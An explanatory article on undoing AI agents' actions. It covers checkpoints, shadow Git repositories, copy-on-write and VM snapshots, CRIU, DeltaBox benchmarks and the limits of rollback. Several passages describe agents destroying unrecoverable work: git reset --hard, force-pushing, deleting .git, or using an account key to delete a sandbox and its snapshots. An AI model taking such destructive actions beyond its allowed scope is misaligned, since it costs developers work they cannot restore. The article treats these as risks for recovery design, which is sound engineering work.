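# Undoing what AI agents do: checkpoints, snapshots, backups and the limits of rollback

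## What it means to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change things outside the model. Agents edit files, run commands, update databases, delete documents, deploy software and send messages. A mistake in a tool call leaves a change behind, such as a wrong figure in a ledger or a missing folder. Undoing the change means restoring whatever was affected to its earlier condition or, if that is impossible, making up for the change in some other way.

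Most of the underlying ideas come from work on databases and mail servers that is decades older than language models. They matter more now because agents work for longer without supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the length of the tasks that AI systems complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. An agent also writes and runs its commands without a person reading each one, so it may break a working system before the user notices, as *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. One command can delete in seconds files that a company took years to build up. Reversals already seem to be routine. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action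 and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures. The 79% figure doesn't show how much was at stake each time.

### How an agent acts

A program called the harness sends the model a context, which contains the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results. The model replies with text that names a tool and gives the details of the request. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the task ends. Some tools run commands on the same machine as the harness. Others send requests to a remote service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and such services.

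The model by itself only produces text, so it changes the world through tool calls. The time between calls is a natural point for the harness to save state. But a single call can still do a great deal, since running a script counts as one call whether it changes one record or every record.

Suppose a company asks an agent to correct a batch of invoices that used the wrong tax rate. The agent edits the script that computes the totals and runs it, which changes 400 rows in the company's invoice database. It deletes a cloud folder of invoices that look out of date, and it emails 40 customers to tell them what they now owe. Then an accountant notices that the new rate is also wrong.

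### Three kinds of state

A system's "state" is everything that a complete description of it at a given moment would contain. For undoing an agent's actions, it helps to separate the agent's own state, the environment its operator controls, and the outside world.

The agent's own state consists of the conversation so far, the plan and any notes in memory. The harness holds all of this as data, so it can always return it to an earlier step. The main distinction in *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) is between what an agent has taken in, which is always reversible, and what it has done to the world, which is only partly reversible.

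The environment consists of the files, running programs and databases that the operator (the person or organisation running the agent) controls. The operator can copy these in advance and restore them from the copy later. Whether that works depends on what the operator saved and how recently.

Everything else belongs to the outside world: customers' inboxes, a bank's ledger, another firm's systems, and what people have already read. The operator can send requests into this world but cannot restore it to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, explains that payments and messages often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them. Of the 435 works in the survey's corpus, only 27 expose any rollback mechanism.

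Researchers draw these lines differently. Wu and colleagues put databases and mailboxes in the outside world, because restoring an agent does not restore them. Guo and colleagues separate the agent's sandbox, an isolated space where its local commands run, from every remote service. Control is the more useful test of whether anyone can undo the damage. The company's invoice database counts as environment even if it runs on another machine, since the company can restore it by other means. The cloud folder is a mixed case because the company owns the files, but the provider's rules determine how long a deleted file remains recoverable.

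### The recovery boundary

Rollback means returning some state to an earlier recorded version. The record may be a checkpoint, which saves selected state during the agent's work, or a snapshot, which copies a whole filesystem, disk, database or running machine as it stood at one moment. Both leave some state out. The recovery boundary separates the state that a given rollback restores from the state it leaves as it is.

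Wu and colleagues examined 12 checkpointing systems for agents and found that most take one of three approaches to what they save. Some save only the harness's record of the conversation and the progress of the work. Others save the project files as well, or instead. A few save an entire sandbox, including its memory and running programs.

In their formal model, *P* is the set of all components of the agent system, such as the conversation, the workspace and each running tool, and *K* is the subset that a checkpoint covers. A rollback at time *t* returns every component in *K* to its saved state. Components outside *K* keep their current state, restart, or get their state from some other source. The outside world, *W*, stays as it is at time *t*. The agent therefore resumes from a mixture of old and new state that may never have existed at any single moment. This can happen even when *K*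 equals *P*, because *W* has changed since the checkpoint.

In the invoice case, rewinding only the conversation would remove the agent's record of running the script but leave the 400 rows changed. On resuming, the agent could easily apply the correction a second time.

An agent restored to an earlier state may also repeat its error. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full and judge whether returning the agent to the step before its error would have been enough. Claude judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have carried out again. Most of the runs were attempts to answer questions, which offer few chances to damage anything, so the result bears on repeated mistakes more than on lasting harm.

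### Restoring, inverting and making amends

People use "undo" for three different operations: restoring an old copy, reversing one particular action, and offsetting an action that can't be reversed.

Restoring an old copy doesn't require anyone to understand what went wrong. For this reason, Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, chose to physically rewind the whole system when they built an undo facility for people who run email servers. A method that reverses changes one by one relies on knowing what the data mean, and it can miss damage that its designers did not foresee. But restoring a copy also discards everything that happened after it was made. An email server restored from last night's backup loses this morning's mail. Brown and Patterson dealt with this by logging users' requests and replaying them after the repair. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a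 guide for designers of cloud software, warns that when several programs share data, restoring the original state can overwrite changes that other programs have made.

An exact inverse of an action *a*, written *a*⁻¹, reverses *a* and leaves everything else alone, so doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the state exactly as it was. If the agent created a file, the inverse is deleting that file. Many actions have no inverse unless someone saved information beforehand. Once a script has overwritten an invoice total, it may be impossible to work out the old total from the new one. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the database pioneer Jim Gray described how a word processor's undo command relies on the program keeping a journal of changes and preserving the old values.

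Guo and colleagues apply this idea to databases that an agent reaches through MCP. Their software sits between the agent and the database and adds two steps to each change:

1. It copies the rows that the agent's command is about to alter or delete.
2. It runs the command.
3. It records the keys, or identifiers, of the rows that the command affected.

The database treats these steps as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does. To undo the command, the software writes the old values back and deletes any rows that the command added. It undoes a series of commands from newest to oldest, and it refuses to run any request that it could not reverse. Guo and colleagues call the reversal a compensating action, although writing the old values back is an inverse in the sense used here. Their guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the agent's part of the database in the meantime,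 which would not hold for an invoice system that a whole department uses.

In the stricter sense, a compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, distinguished "protected" actions, which a database system can reverse if a transaction fails, from "real" ones, which nobody can reverse, such as dispensing cash. Once a transaction commits, even its database changes are final, and only another transaction can alter their effects. In Gray's example, a person who was paid too little receives a second payment. Bookkeepers have long worked this way. They annotate an error and add a compensating entry, but never alter the books, so the books remain a complete history of the business.

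A compensating action may fall well short of restoring the original state. In Microsoft's example, a cancelled flight may not entitle the customer to a full refund. A compensating action can also fail partway through, so Microsoft advises designers to record its progress and make each step safe to repeat. It also advises them to identify in advance any steps that nobody can meaningfully reverse, and to delay those steps until all the critical checks have passed. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into formal classes by how far they can be reversed. They add that a more capable model does not help once an action has been taken, because planning cannot recall a delivered email.

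The invoice agent's four effects call for different mechanisms:

- A file checkpoint could bring back the old version of the script.
- Point-in-time recovery, which rebuilds a database as it stood at a chosen moment from a base backup and a log of later changes, could reverse the changes to the 400 rows.
- The cloud provider's trash could return the folder during its retention window, the period for which the provider keeps deleted files.
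- The 40 emails stay sent, and the company can only follow them with a correction.

### Copy-on-write

Copying a whole disk before every risky step would be slow and would soon fill the available storage. Copy-on-write avoids this by keeping old data in place and storing only what changes.

Suppose the invoice database occupies 1,000 blocks of a disk, and the filesystem keeps a map showing which block holds which part of the data. Taking a snapshot means saving a copy of the map, which is tiny. The agent's script then changes rows in 12 of the blocks. The filesystem writes the new versions of those blocks into free space and points the current map at them. The 12 old blocks stay where they were because the saved map still points to them. The disk now holds 1,012 blocks of invoice data, whereas a full copy would have brought the total to 2,000. Rolling back means making the saved map current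 again.

The same method produces branches, which are separate, writable versions that start from the same state. Each branch has its own map, and the branches share every block that none of them has changed.

Sharing blocks saves space, but the snapshot and the live database in the example have 988 blocks in common, so if the disk fails, both are lost. A snapshot on the same disk protects well against a bad edit but not against disk failure. Old snapshots also take up more space over time, because each one keeps the blocks that later work has replaced.

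### How much is lost, and how long recovery takes

Organisations that plan for computer failures set two standard targets, and both apply to agents. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2010, defines them. The recovery point objective is the moment before a disruption to which the organisation can recover its data, and it reflects how much recent work the organisation is willing to lose. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can remain unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the organisation's work becomes unacceptable.

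If the company backs up its invoices at midnight and the agent runs the script at three in the afternoon, restoring the backup loses fifteen hours of work. If the company also saved a log of changes every five minutes, it would lose at most five minutes. Recovery time is separate from the amount of work lost, since a very recent copy may take hours to load and check, while a day-old snapshot on the same disk may be ready almost at once.

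Faster recovery generally costs more. NIST contrasts cheap tape backup, for systems that can wait, with a mirrored system that is ready immediately. Mirroring protects against equipment failure but is a poor defence against an agent's mistakes, because the mirror copies the agent's deletions along with every other change.

NIST wrote these definitions with outages in mind. People tend to notice an outage quickly, but wrong values in 400 rows may go unnoticed for days. If the script ran on Tuesday and the accountant finds the error on Thursday, restoring the entire database to Tuesday's state discards two days of correct entries, however often the company makes backups. It would be better to reset only the 400 rows, if the company kept their old values and nobody has worked on those rows since.

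## File checkpoints and rewind in coding agents

Several widely used coding agents have a rewind command that returns project files to an earlier point in the session. They save the files in one of two ways. Anthropic's Claude Code copies a file just before its own editing tool changes it. Cline, Gemini CLI and Hermes record the whole project folder in a hidden repository of Git, the program most developers use to keep versions of their code. The difference matters most for shell commands, typed instructions that let an agent run any program on the machine.

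### Copying each file before an edit

Claude Code starts a new checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. Anthropic documents what happens next:

1. The model asks to change a file through one of three editing tools, called Write, Edit and NotebookEdit.
2. The harness copies the file as it stands, then lets the tool run.
3. If the user later rewinds to that prompt, the harness writes the saved contents back and deletes any files that the editing tools have created since.

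Checkpointing an edit takes little work when the agent uses an editing tool, because the request specifies which file will change and the harness copies only that file. But the harness can't determine from the text of a shell command which files the command will change.

Anthropic's rewind menu lists the user's prompts. For each one, the user can restore the code, the conversation, or both. Restoring only the code leaves a record in the conversation of edits that no longer exist, which can cause errors when the model resumes. If the editing tools changed nothing after the chosen prompt, the menu has no option to restore code, even if shell commands have changed many files.

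Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. A cleanup routine deletes the copies about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic says users can change this period, but not to less than a day. Until the copies are deleted, a user can close a session, resume it later and still rewind. After that, a rewind can fail with a message that it restored no files.

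The design leaves four gaps:

- **Shell commands.** A rewind doesn't reverse what a shell command did to a file, unless an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation.
- **Subagents.** A subagent is another agent that the main one starts for part of a job. A rewind leaves most subagents' edits in place, including fixes from a code review that runs in the background. The exception is a skill, or packaged set of instructions, that runs in the foreground during the user's own turn.
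- **Edits made elsewhere.** Claude Code normally misses changes that the user makes in another program, or that a second session makes, unless they affect a file that the current session has also edited.
- **Linked files.** A symlink is a pointer to a file stored somewhere else, and a hard link is a second name for the same stored file. A rewind skips both and reports how many files it skipped.

Version 2.1.216 introduced the rule on links. Before that, a rewind wrote and deleted through links. This could affect files outside the project, since the package manager pnpm uses hard links to share one stored copy of a file among many projects.

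Other code editors work similarly. In the editor version of Amazon's Kiro, the harness saves a file whenever one of its built-in tools modifies it, according to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*. The harness misses changes made by shell commands and MCP tools. Restoring a checkpoint also discards any edits the developer has since made by hand to the saved files.

VS Code saves the affected workspace files before it processes each request. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* states that restoring these files also removes the later turns of the conversation, but doesn't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests or deployments. Developers using Copilot in VS Code can also undo a single edit without changing the conversation.

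Cursor said in April 2026 that its editor saves the state of all modified files before the agent makes significant changes. A forum answer, *Cursor 3*, specifies that the editor creates a checkpoint on every prompt where the agent changes code. Another, *Checkpoint storage question*, says that checkpoints survive a restart but disappear when the user deletes the chat.

### Recording the whole project in a shadow repository

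Git stores the contents of a file under an identifier that it computes from those contents, so identical files take up space only once. A tree lists the files in a folder, with the identifier of each one's contents. A commit points to a tree that describes the whole project at one moment, and adds a date, a message and a link to the previous commit. As with copy-on-write, each new commit reuses the stored contents of every file that hasn't changed.

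Git normally keeps all of this in a folder called `.git` inside the project. A shadow repository is a second store, elsewhere on the disk, that records the same project files. The harness can save to it after every step without adding anything to the developer's own history. To restore a checkpoint, the harness writes the files in the saved tree back into the project. This requires only a tree, and the shadow repository for Docker's agent stores trees and never writes commits.

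Coding agents save checkpoints at different times. Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, commits the project after every tool call, including shell commands. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, each commit also includes files that the project's own Git repository does not track. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

Gemini CLI instead saves a checkpoint just before it runs an editing tool that the user has approved. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that the checkpoint also holds the conversation and the pending tool call. After a restore, Gemini CLI proposes the same call again, and the user can run it, change it or ignore it. The feature is off by default.

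Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, saves a checkpoint before an edit and before shell commands that it recognises as destructive. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists such commands, including `rm`, which deletes files, `mv`, which moves them, and several Git commands. Hermes makes at most one checkpoint per folder each turn. It also saves the current state before a rollback, so the user can undo the rollback.

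By default, a Hermes rollback is meant to preserve the developer's own work. Hermes records a fingerprint of each file as its editing tools last wrote it. If a file no longer matches its fingerprint, or if those tools never wrote it, the rollback leaves the file alone and lists it in the output. Adding `--all` to the command restores everything, including files the developer edited by hand.

The command-line version of Kiro has an experimental shadow repository as well. According to Kiro's *Checkpointing*, an ordinary restore reverts modified files and brings back deleted ones but keeps files created after the checkpoint. A "hard" restore also deletes those newer files. Kiro deletes the shadow repository when the session ends.

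Saving the entire project takes more time and storage than saving one file. Cline warns that checkpoints may slow the agent down and take up significant storage in very large projects. Nous Research made checkpoints optional in Hermes because most users never roll back and the saved checkpoints take up more space over time. Hermes skips files over 10 MB, folders with more than 50,000 files, and folders such as `node_modules` and `.venv`, where JavaScript and Python projects keep installed packages.

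Some of these omissions are easy to overlook. Hermes runs the tool even if the snapshot fails, so it can delete files without a checkpoint to restore them from. If a project contains another Git repository, a Hermes checkpoint may record only a reference to one of that repository's commits, so the checkpoint can't restore the inner repository's uncommitted edits. In that case Hermes refuses to roll back the whole project, though it can still restore other files one at a time. Hermes takes no checkpoints when the agent's commands run in a container, a kind of isolated environment.

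Docker's agent never includes files on the project's Git ignore list, or new files larger than 2 MiB, in its snapshots. Developers commonly put files containing passwords and local settings on the ignore list to keep them out of shared code. If the agent deletes one of these files, neither the project's commits nor Docker's snapshots can restore it.

OpenAI's Codex has used a third arrangement, introduced in the code change *feat: git tooling for undo*. Codex stores "ghost commits" in the project's own repository without attaching them to any branch, and an undo copies the files back from the ghost commit. The feature list once described undo as experimental and on by default, but a later change, *chore: drop undo from the docs*, removed the entry. The switch remained for a time, and *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135* (Vaughan, 2026) shows the command that turns it on. In an OpenAI forum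 thread, */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, one user asks for `/undo` to return, and another confirms that going back in a Codex conversation does not revert the code.

| Tool | When it saves | What it saves | Limits and retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | At each prompt, with a copy before each tracked edit | Files that its editing tools change | 100 checkpoints per session; about 30 days |
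| Kiro, editor | At each prompt, with a copy at each tracked edit | Files that its built-in tools change | None documented |
| Microsoft's VS Code | Before each request | Affected workspace files | None documented |
| Cursor | Before significant changes | All modified files | Lost when the user deletes the chat |
| Cline | After each edit or command | All project files | No default limit |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Before an approved edit | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | None documented |
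| Nous Research's Hermes | Before an edit or a listed command, once per folder per turn | Project files, minus excluded folders | 20 checkpoints per project; 500 MB in total; 7 days after last use |
| Kiro, command line | At each turn and tool call | Files modified during the session | Until the session ends |

### One session under each design

Suppose the invoice agent takes three steps in a single turn. It changes the tax rate in `totals.py` with its editing tool, deletes `old_rates.csv` with the shell command `rm`, and installs a package for the whole machine with another shell command. The developer then wants to go back to the start of the turn.

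Claude Code saved `totals.py` before the edit, so a rewind restores it. The agent never used an editing tool on `old_rates.csv`, so that file stays deleted. If the agent had edited it earlier in the conversation, Claude Code would have had a copy to restore. The developer is unlikely to remember which files the agent edited, so they can't easily predict which deletions a rewind will reverse.

Gemini CLI saved the whole project just before the edit, while `old_rates.csv` still existed, so a restore brings back both files. If the agent had deleted `old_rates.csv` before editing the script, the checkpoint would not have included the deleted file, and the developer would need an older checkpoint to recover it.

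Hermes avoids that problem because `rm` itself triggers a checkpoint, which contains both files whichever step came first. But the default rollback restores only files in the ledger, which records only what the editing tools wrote. It would therefore skip `old_rates.csv` unless the developer added `--all` or asked for the file by name.

Cline gives the developer the most choice because it saved the project after each step. The checkpoint from just after the edit contains the new tax rate and the file that was later deleted, so restoring it reverses the deletion and keeps the edit. Restoring an earlier checkpoint reverses both changes.

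The package stays installed in every case. Wu and colleagues note that checkpoints of this kind generally leave out installed system software, running programs and anything outside the chosen folder. Installing the package inside the project wouldn't necessarily help, because Hermes excludes the usual package folders. The leftover package often does no harm, and the developer can uninstall it by hand. It matters more if installing it replaced a version that other programs on the machine depend on.

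### Why ordinary commits are still necessary

Anthropic and Cursor both tell users to keep using Git for permanent history. Checkpoints are usually stored on one machine, and most of them expire or disappear with the session. They also depend on the tool that made them. In a bug report titled *Restore Checkpoint button missing in local Agent chat despite checkpoints on disk*, a Cursor user found about 69 checkpoint folders on the computer but no button to restore them, although the agent could still copy the files back. According to the forum answer in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor's cloud agents have no restore button by design because their changes happen on a remote machine.

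A commit lasts as long as the developer keeps it. It has a message describing what changed, and the developer can push a copy to a server in case the laptop is lost. Committing just before an agent starts work gives the developer a known state to return to, whichever tool the agent uses. Nous Research also suggests giving each session its own worktree, a separate working folder attached to the same repository, so that the agent doesn't edit the files the developer has open.

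Commits don't protect uncommitted work, and an agent that can run shell commands can use Git to delete it. The command `git reset --hard` returns every file that Git tracks to its state in the last commit, discarding any edits made since. `git clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track. Both are common ways to clear up after a failed attempt, but they can remove the developer's uncommitted work along with the agent's.

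The surrounding software can cause the same loss. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user named Razumovskiy reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. Cursor replied that its checkpoints never use those commands, and that a bug had apparently caused an internal operation to run them without asking. The changes were probably recoverable, since `git stash` saves edits in a special commit before removing them from the project. Cursor advised committing often during long sessions until it had fixed the problem.

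Agents can also rewrite committed history. If a branch contains commits A, B and C, and the agent resets it to A, the branch's history now ends at A. If the agent then force-pushes the branch, which makes the server accept the shorter history, colleagues will no longer see B and C in the server's copy of the branch.

Git doesn't delete the two commits straight away. Its reference log, or reflog, records locally which commit each branch and the working folder have pointed to over time, and the entry from just before the reset still contains C's identifier. The developer can create a new branch at C, which also restores B because C links to it, and push that branch to the server. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, but only 30 for commits that are no longer part of the branch's history, such as B and C. After that, Git's routine cleanup may delete the commits.

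The reflog records only commits, so it can't recover uncommitted edits. Git does store the contents of files that the developer staged with `git add`, the step before a commit, and `git fsck --lost-found` can often find those contents, though without the file names. Git has no copy of a file that was never staged or committed.

The reflog is also stored in the `.git` folder, so an agent that deletes this folder destroys both the reflog and the local commits. A shadow repository elsewhere on the disk would still have the project's files, but the developer would need a copy of the repository from another machine to recover the history.

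## Snapshots of filesystems and running machines

File checkpoints leave out installed system packages and running programs. If the agent started a web server, for example, the server keeps running after a restore with the data it had already loaded into memory. Wider snapshots can include them. A filesystem snapshot holds every file on a disk or volume, including installed packages. A process checkpoint holds running programs and their memory. A virtual-machine snapshot holds the memory of an entire simulated computer, usually along with its disk.

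### Filesystem snapshots

The filesystems Btrfs and ZFS have built-in copy-on-write snapshots. If an administrator takes a snapshot before the agent installs a package, restoring the snapshot removes the package and brings back any version it replaced. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a snapshot with Btrfs or the Linux volume manager LVM takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to make and between 10 milliseconds and a second to restore.

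A layered filesystem, such as Linux's overlayfs, stores all changes in one writable layer on top of read-only layers, which usually hold the operating system and installed software. When a program changes a file from a read-only layer, overlayfs first copies the file into the top layer, and programs that open the file afterwards get the copy. Deleting the top layer returns the disk to its starting state.

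Docker containers generally use such layers, and the command `docker commit` saves the top one. Going back to a saved layer means starting a new container, which Dong and colleagues estimate takes 1 to 10 seconds. It also ends every program that was running in the old container.

Any snapshot that contains only files has this drawback. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes for agents, offers such snapshots as an option. According to E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*, a sandbox restored from one reboots from its disk, which takes several seconds. The files survive, but running programs and data in memory are lost, and the user has to restart any services. In return, the snapshot is smaller and faster to take. Tensorlake, a similar service, saves only the filesystem by default, according to Tensorlake's *Snapshots*.

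Losing the contents of memory hardly matters if an agent keeps all its work on disk, but it matters much more if the agent has a long-running Python session with a large dataset loaded. Dong and colleagues tested a method that saved files but not memory, and restoring an earlier state took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying the files took only 4% of that time. The rest was spent restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and rerunning its earlier actions.

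### Process checkpoints

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves running programs to disk and later restarts them where they left off. CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore* describes the procedure. CRIU freezes a program and all the processes it has started, then looks up which files, pipes and areas of memory each process is using. It briefly inserts a small piece of its own code into each process to copy out the memory. To restore the program, CRIU recreates the tree of processes, reopens their files, puts their memory back at the same addresses and lets them continue from the instruction where they stopped.

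CRIU records the names of open files and reopens them by name, mostly without saving their contents. CRIU's *Memory dumping and restoring* explains that it also skips any memory that is an unchanged copy of a file, such as a shared library's code, and reloads it from disk when restoring. A Red Hat article on moving containers between machines notes that the libraries must therefore be exactly the same as they were at the checkpoint. If an agent upgrades a library after the checkpoint, restoring the processes without also restoring the files may fail.

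CRIU can't save every program. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists programs that have opened a hardware device (with some exceptions), programs running under a debugger, and graphical programs on an ordinary Linux desktop. These graphical programs have part of their state in the separate process that draws the screen.

### Why files and memory must go back together

Suppose the invoice agent has a Python session open. After a checkpoint, the agent creates a file of tax rates called `new_rates.csv`, and the session reads it. The rates turn out to be wrong, so the developer restores the files but leaves the session running. This removes `new_rates.csv` from the disk, but the session still has the wrong rates in memory. If the session now saves the invoice totals, it writes the error back to the disk, and if it tries to read the file again, it crashes.

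Restoring only the session causes the opposite mismatch. The session goes back to a point before `new_rates.csv` existed, but the files on disk stay at their later versions.

On Linux, a program can go on using a file after it has been deleted. The file's name disappears from the folder, but Linux keeps the contents until the last program closes the file. CRIU's *Invisible files* explains that CRIU has to copy the contents of such a file into the checkpoint, because no filename on the disk leads to them any more. By default, CRIU refuses to copy deleted files larger than 1 MB.

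Ordinary software keeps deleted files open often enough to cause checkpoint failures. In a 2025 bug report, *Checkpoint fails for containers with deleted-but-open files in --overlay2=none mode*, a user called andrew-anthropic described such failures in gVisor, Google's sandbox for containers, with a browser, the package manager npm and several other programs. gVisor's developers added support for deleted files and then for deleted folders.

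Another user then got an error during a restore, when gVisor tried to recreate a deleted file but a file with the same name already existed. A maintainer suspected that the disk had changed since the checkpoint and warned that such changes break a restore. The user suspected a bug in gVisor.

Lokier (2010), replying to a proposed Linux patch called *c/r: dump open file descriptors*, worried about faulty restores that appear to succeed, which are harder to notice than restores that fail. If another program had replaced a file with a new one of the same name, the restored program could open the wrong file and corrupt its data from then on.

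By default, CRIU avoids some of these problems by ending the processes once it has saved them, so they can't change any more files. But an agent's processes have to keep running after a checkpoint so the agent can continue its work. CRIU has an option to leave processes running, which its manual calls "pretty dangerous", advising users to take a filesystem snapshot at the same moment. Guo and colleagues combine CRIU with copy-on-write filesystem snapshots in this way.

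### Virtual-machine snapshots

A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware. The software that runs it can save the whole machine from outside, including programs that CRIU cannot save, without examining each program. Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon, runs small virtual machines for cloud services, including E2B's sandboxes.

To take a snapshot, the user pauses the machine, and Firecracker writes the memory and the state of the simulated hardware to files. crosvm, a similar program from Google, has to pause the machine's devices as well. Its *Architecture* document explains that no operation can read all of the state at once, so anything still running could change partway through. Firecracker can also save only the memory that has changed since the last snapshot, but the user must merge these partial snapshots into a full one before loading it.

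Firecracker's snapshots don't include the disk, so users have to copy it themselves. If they don't copy it at the same time as they save the memory, the restored machine's memory and files will come from different moments.

E2B saves both the filesystem and memory by default. According to E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*, taking a snapshot briefly pauses the sandbox and drops its open network connections. To roll back, the user starts a new sandbox from the snapshot, and the harness has to send later commands to that sandbox instead of the old one.

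E2B's *Sandbox persistence* says that pausing a sandbox saves its files and memory and takes about 4 seconds per GiB of memory, while resuming takes about a second. At that rate, a sandbox with 8 GiB of memory would take about half a minute to pause.

After a whole machine is restored, its clock continues from the time of the snapshot until something corrects it. The machine may also generate the same "random" identifiers or security keys twice, because the saved memory includes the numbers from which it derives them. Firecracker's developers consider it insecure to resume one saved state more than once without a safeguard. Even an ordinary rollback runs the saved state a second time, because the original machine kept running after the snapshot. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells developers to create identifiers and secrets only after a restored machine has started.

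### How DeltaBox makes snapshots fast

Saving a whole machine after every action is slow and mostly unnecessary. Dong and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, found that coding agents searching for solutions changed, on average, 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the filesystem at each step. Their system, DeltaBox, runs inside a Firecracker virtual machine and saves only the changes.

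For files, DeltaBox uses a modified overlayfs that, unlike the ordinary version, can rearrange its layers while programs have files open. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox makes the writable layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer on top to hold later changes. To roll back, it returns to the set of layers that existed at the checkpoint and adds another empty one. Switching layers takes 0.19 milliseconds, however old the checkpoint is. The disk format is also copy-on-write, so a small edit to a large file takes little extra space.

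To checkpoint memory, DeltaBox uses `fork`, a Linux operation that duplicates a running process. The duplicate is copy-on-write, so the two processes share any memory that neither has changed. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the agent's process and freezes the duplicate as a template. To roll back, it forks the template, which produces a process with the old memory and leaves the template available for further rollbacks. CRIU also saves the process to disk in the background, so DeltaBox can delete the template if memory runs short.

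DeltaBox keeps the connection to the language model in a separate process that it never rolls back, because a forked process can't safely inherit live network connections. If the agent's process has several threads or has started other programs that are still running, DeltaBox can't use a template, so it uses CRIU's copy instead.

DeltaBox takes a checkpoint between actions, when the agent's process is idle, so the files and the memory match. A checkpoint becomes available for rollback only once it is complete, which prevents a crash from leaving half of one in use. Restoring works as follows:

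1. DeltaBox stops the agent's current process.
2. It switches the filesystem to the layers from the checkpoint.
3. It forks the template, which can happen at the same time as the switch.
4. The new process waits for a command, and DeltaBox sends one only after both the switch and the fork have finished.

The wait in the last step stops the restored process from reading or changing files that the rollback is about to discard. If a program still has a file open that existed only in a discarded layer, DeltaBox lets the program keep using the file's contents, but the file doesn't reappear on the disk.

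### What the measurements cover

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects for agents to fix. The agents used tree search, trying one step, returning to an earlier state and trying another. Each session had 30 rounds, with an average of 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 rollbacks. The researchers recorded the sessions and replayed them on each system, so every system handled the same changes. The table gives each system's average times.

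| Method | How it saves state | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and replay | Copies the original files, then repeats the agent's actions | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker | Changed disk blocks and changed machine memory | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | Changed files and changed process memory | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Changes to the whole machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
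| E2B, self-hosted | Changes to the whole machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Frozen file layer and process template | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds of checkpoint work caused no delay because it ran while the agent was waiting for the language model to reply. Rolling back without a template took 9.29 milliseconds. In replays of 12 complete sessions, saving and restoring state took up 39–51% of the running time with E2B and CubeSandbox, compared with 1–2% with DeltaBox.

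The speed requires more memory. When DeltaBox kept every template, its memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. To use less memory, DeltaBox can limit the number of templates or skip the checkpoint after a command that only reads files. Such commands accounted for 77% of checkpoints in one test. Returning to a skipped point requires running those commands again.

These results are a good guide for agents that search by repeatedly rolling back, but they are less useful for judging recovery from mistakes. If the invoice agent needs one rollback in a week, the difference between 2 milliseconds and half a second doesn't matter. With a slower model, the same snapshots would also take up a smaller share of the total time. An agent that runs a database and several servers would probably change more memory at each step than these agents did, and would need the CRIU copy to roll back. The replays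 also don't test whether a checkpoint is still available when someone discovers an error a week later.

DeltaBox saves less of the machine's state than E2B does. It doesn't save the virtual machine's operating-system kernel or any files outside the folder it manages for the task. A package the agent installed elsewhere on the machine would therefore survive a DeltaBox rollback, but it would be absent from a new E2B sandbox started from a snapshot taken before the installation. Neither system reverses changes to a database on another machine.

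### When an agent deletes the machine itself

DeltaBox stores its templates in the virtual machine's memory, and its file layers and CRIU copies on the virtual machine's disk. Like a snapshot on the same disk as the live data, they can reverse a bad edit, but they are lost if the agent deletes the virtual machine. A paused E2B sandbox has the same weakness, because the `kill` command permanently deletes both the sandbox and its saved state.

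Storing the snapshot separately from the sandbox solves part of the problem, because a developer whose agent deletes only the sandbox can start another from the snapshot. Tensorlake's snapshots remain after the original sandbox is gone, and E2B's last until someone deletes them, as Wu and colleagues note.

The E2B software library that creates snapshots also has commands to list and delete them. An agent that can use the account's key could delete the sandbox and all its snapshots with one short script, perhaps because a user asked it to clear out unused storage. An agent confined to the sandbox without the key couldn't do this. If the agent needs the key, the developer needs a separate backup that the key can't delete.

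## Letting agents explore by trial and rollback

Snapshots also let an agent try one approach, judge the result, return to the saved state and try another. The invoice agent could run its corrected script on a copy of the database in a sandbox and compare the totals with a few invoices that an accountant has checked. If the totals are wrong, the harness restores the sandbox and the agent changes the script. The company's real database stays the same throughout.

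### Tree search, parallel attempts and training

Tree search keeps track of many such attempts. Each node in the tree is a saved state, and each link is an action that leads from one state to the next. The harness repeats three steps:

1. It picks a saved state that looks promising and restores it.
2. It asks the model for an action to try from there.
3. It runs the action, scores the result and saves the new state.

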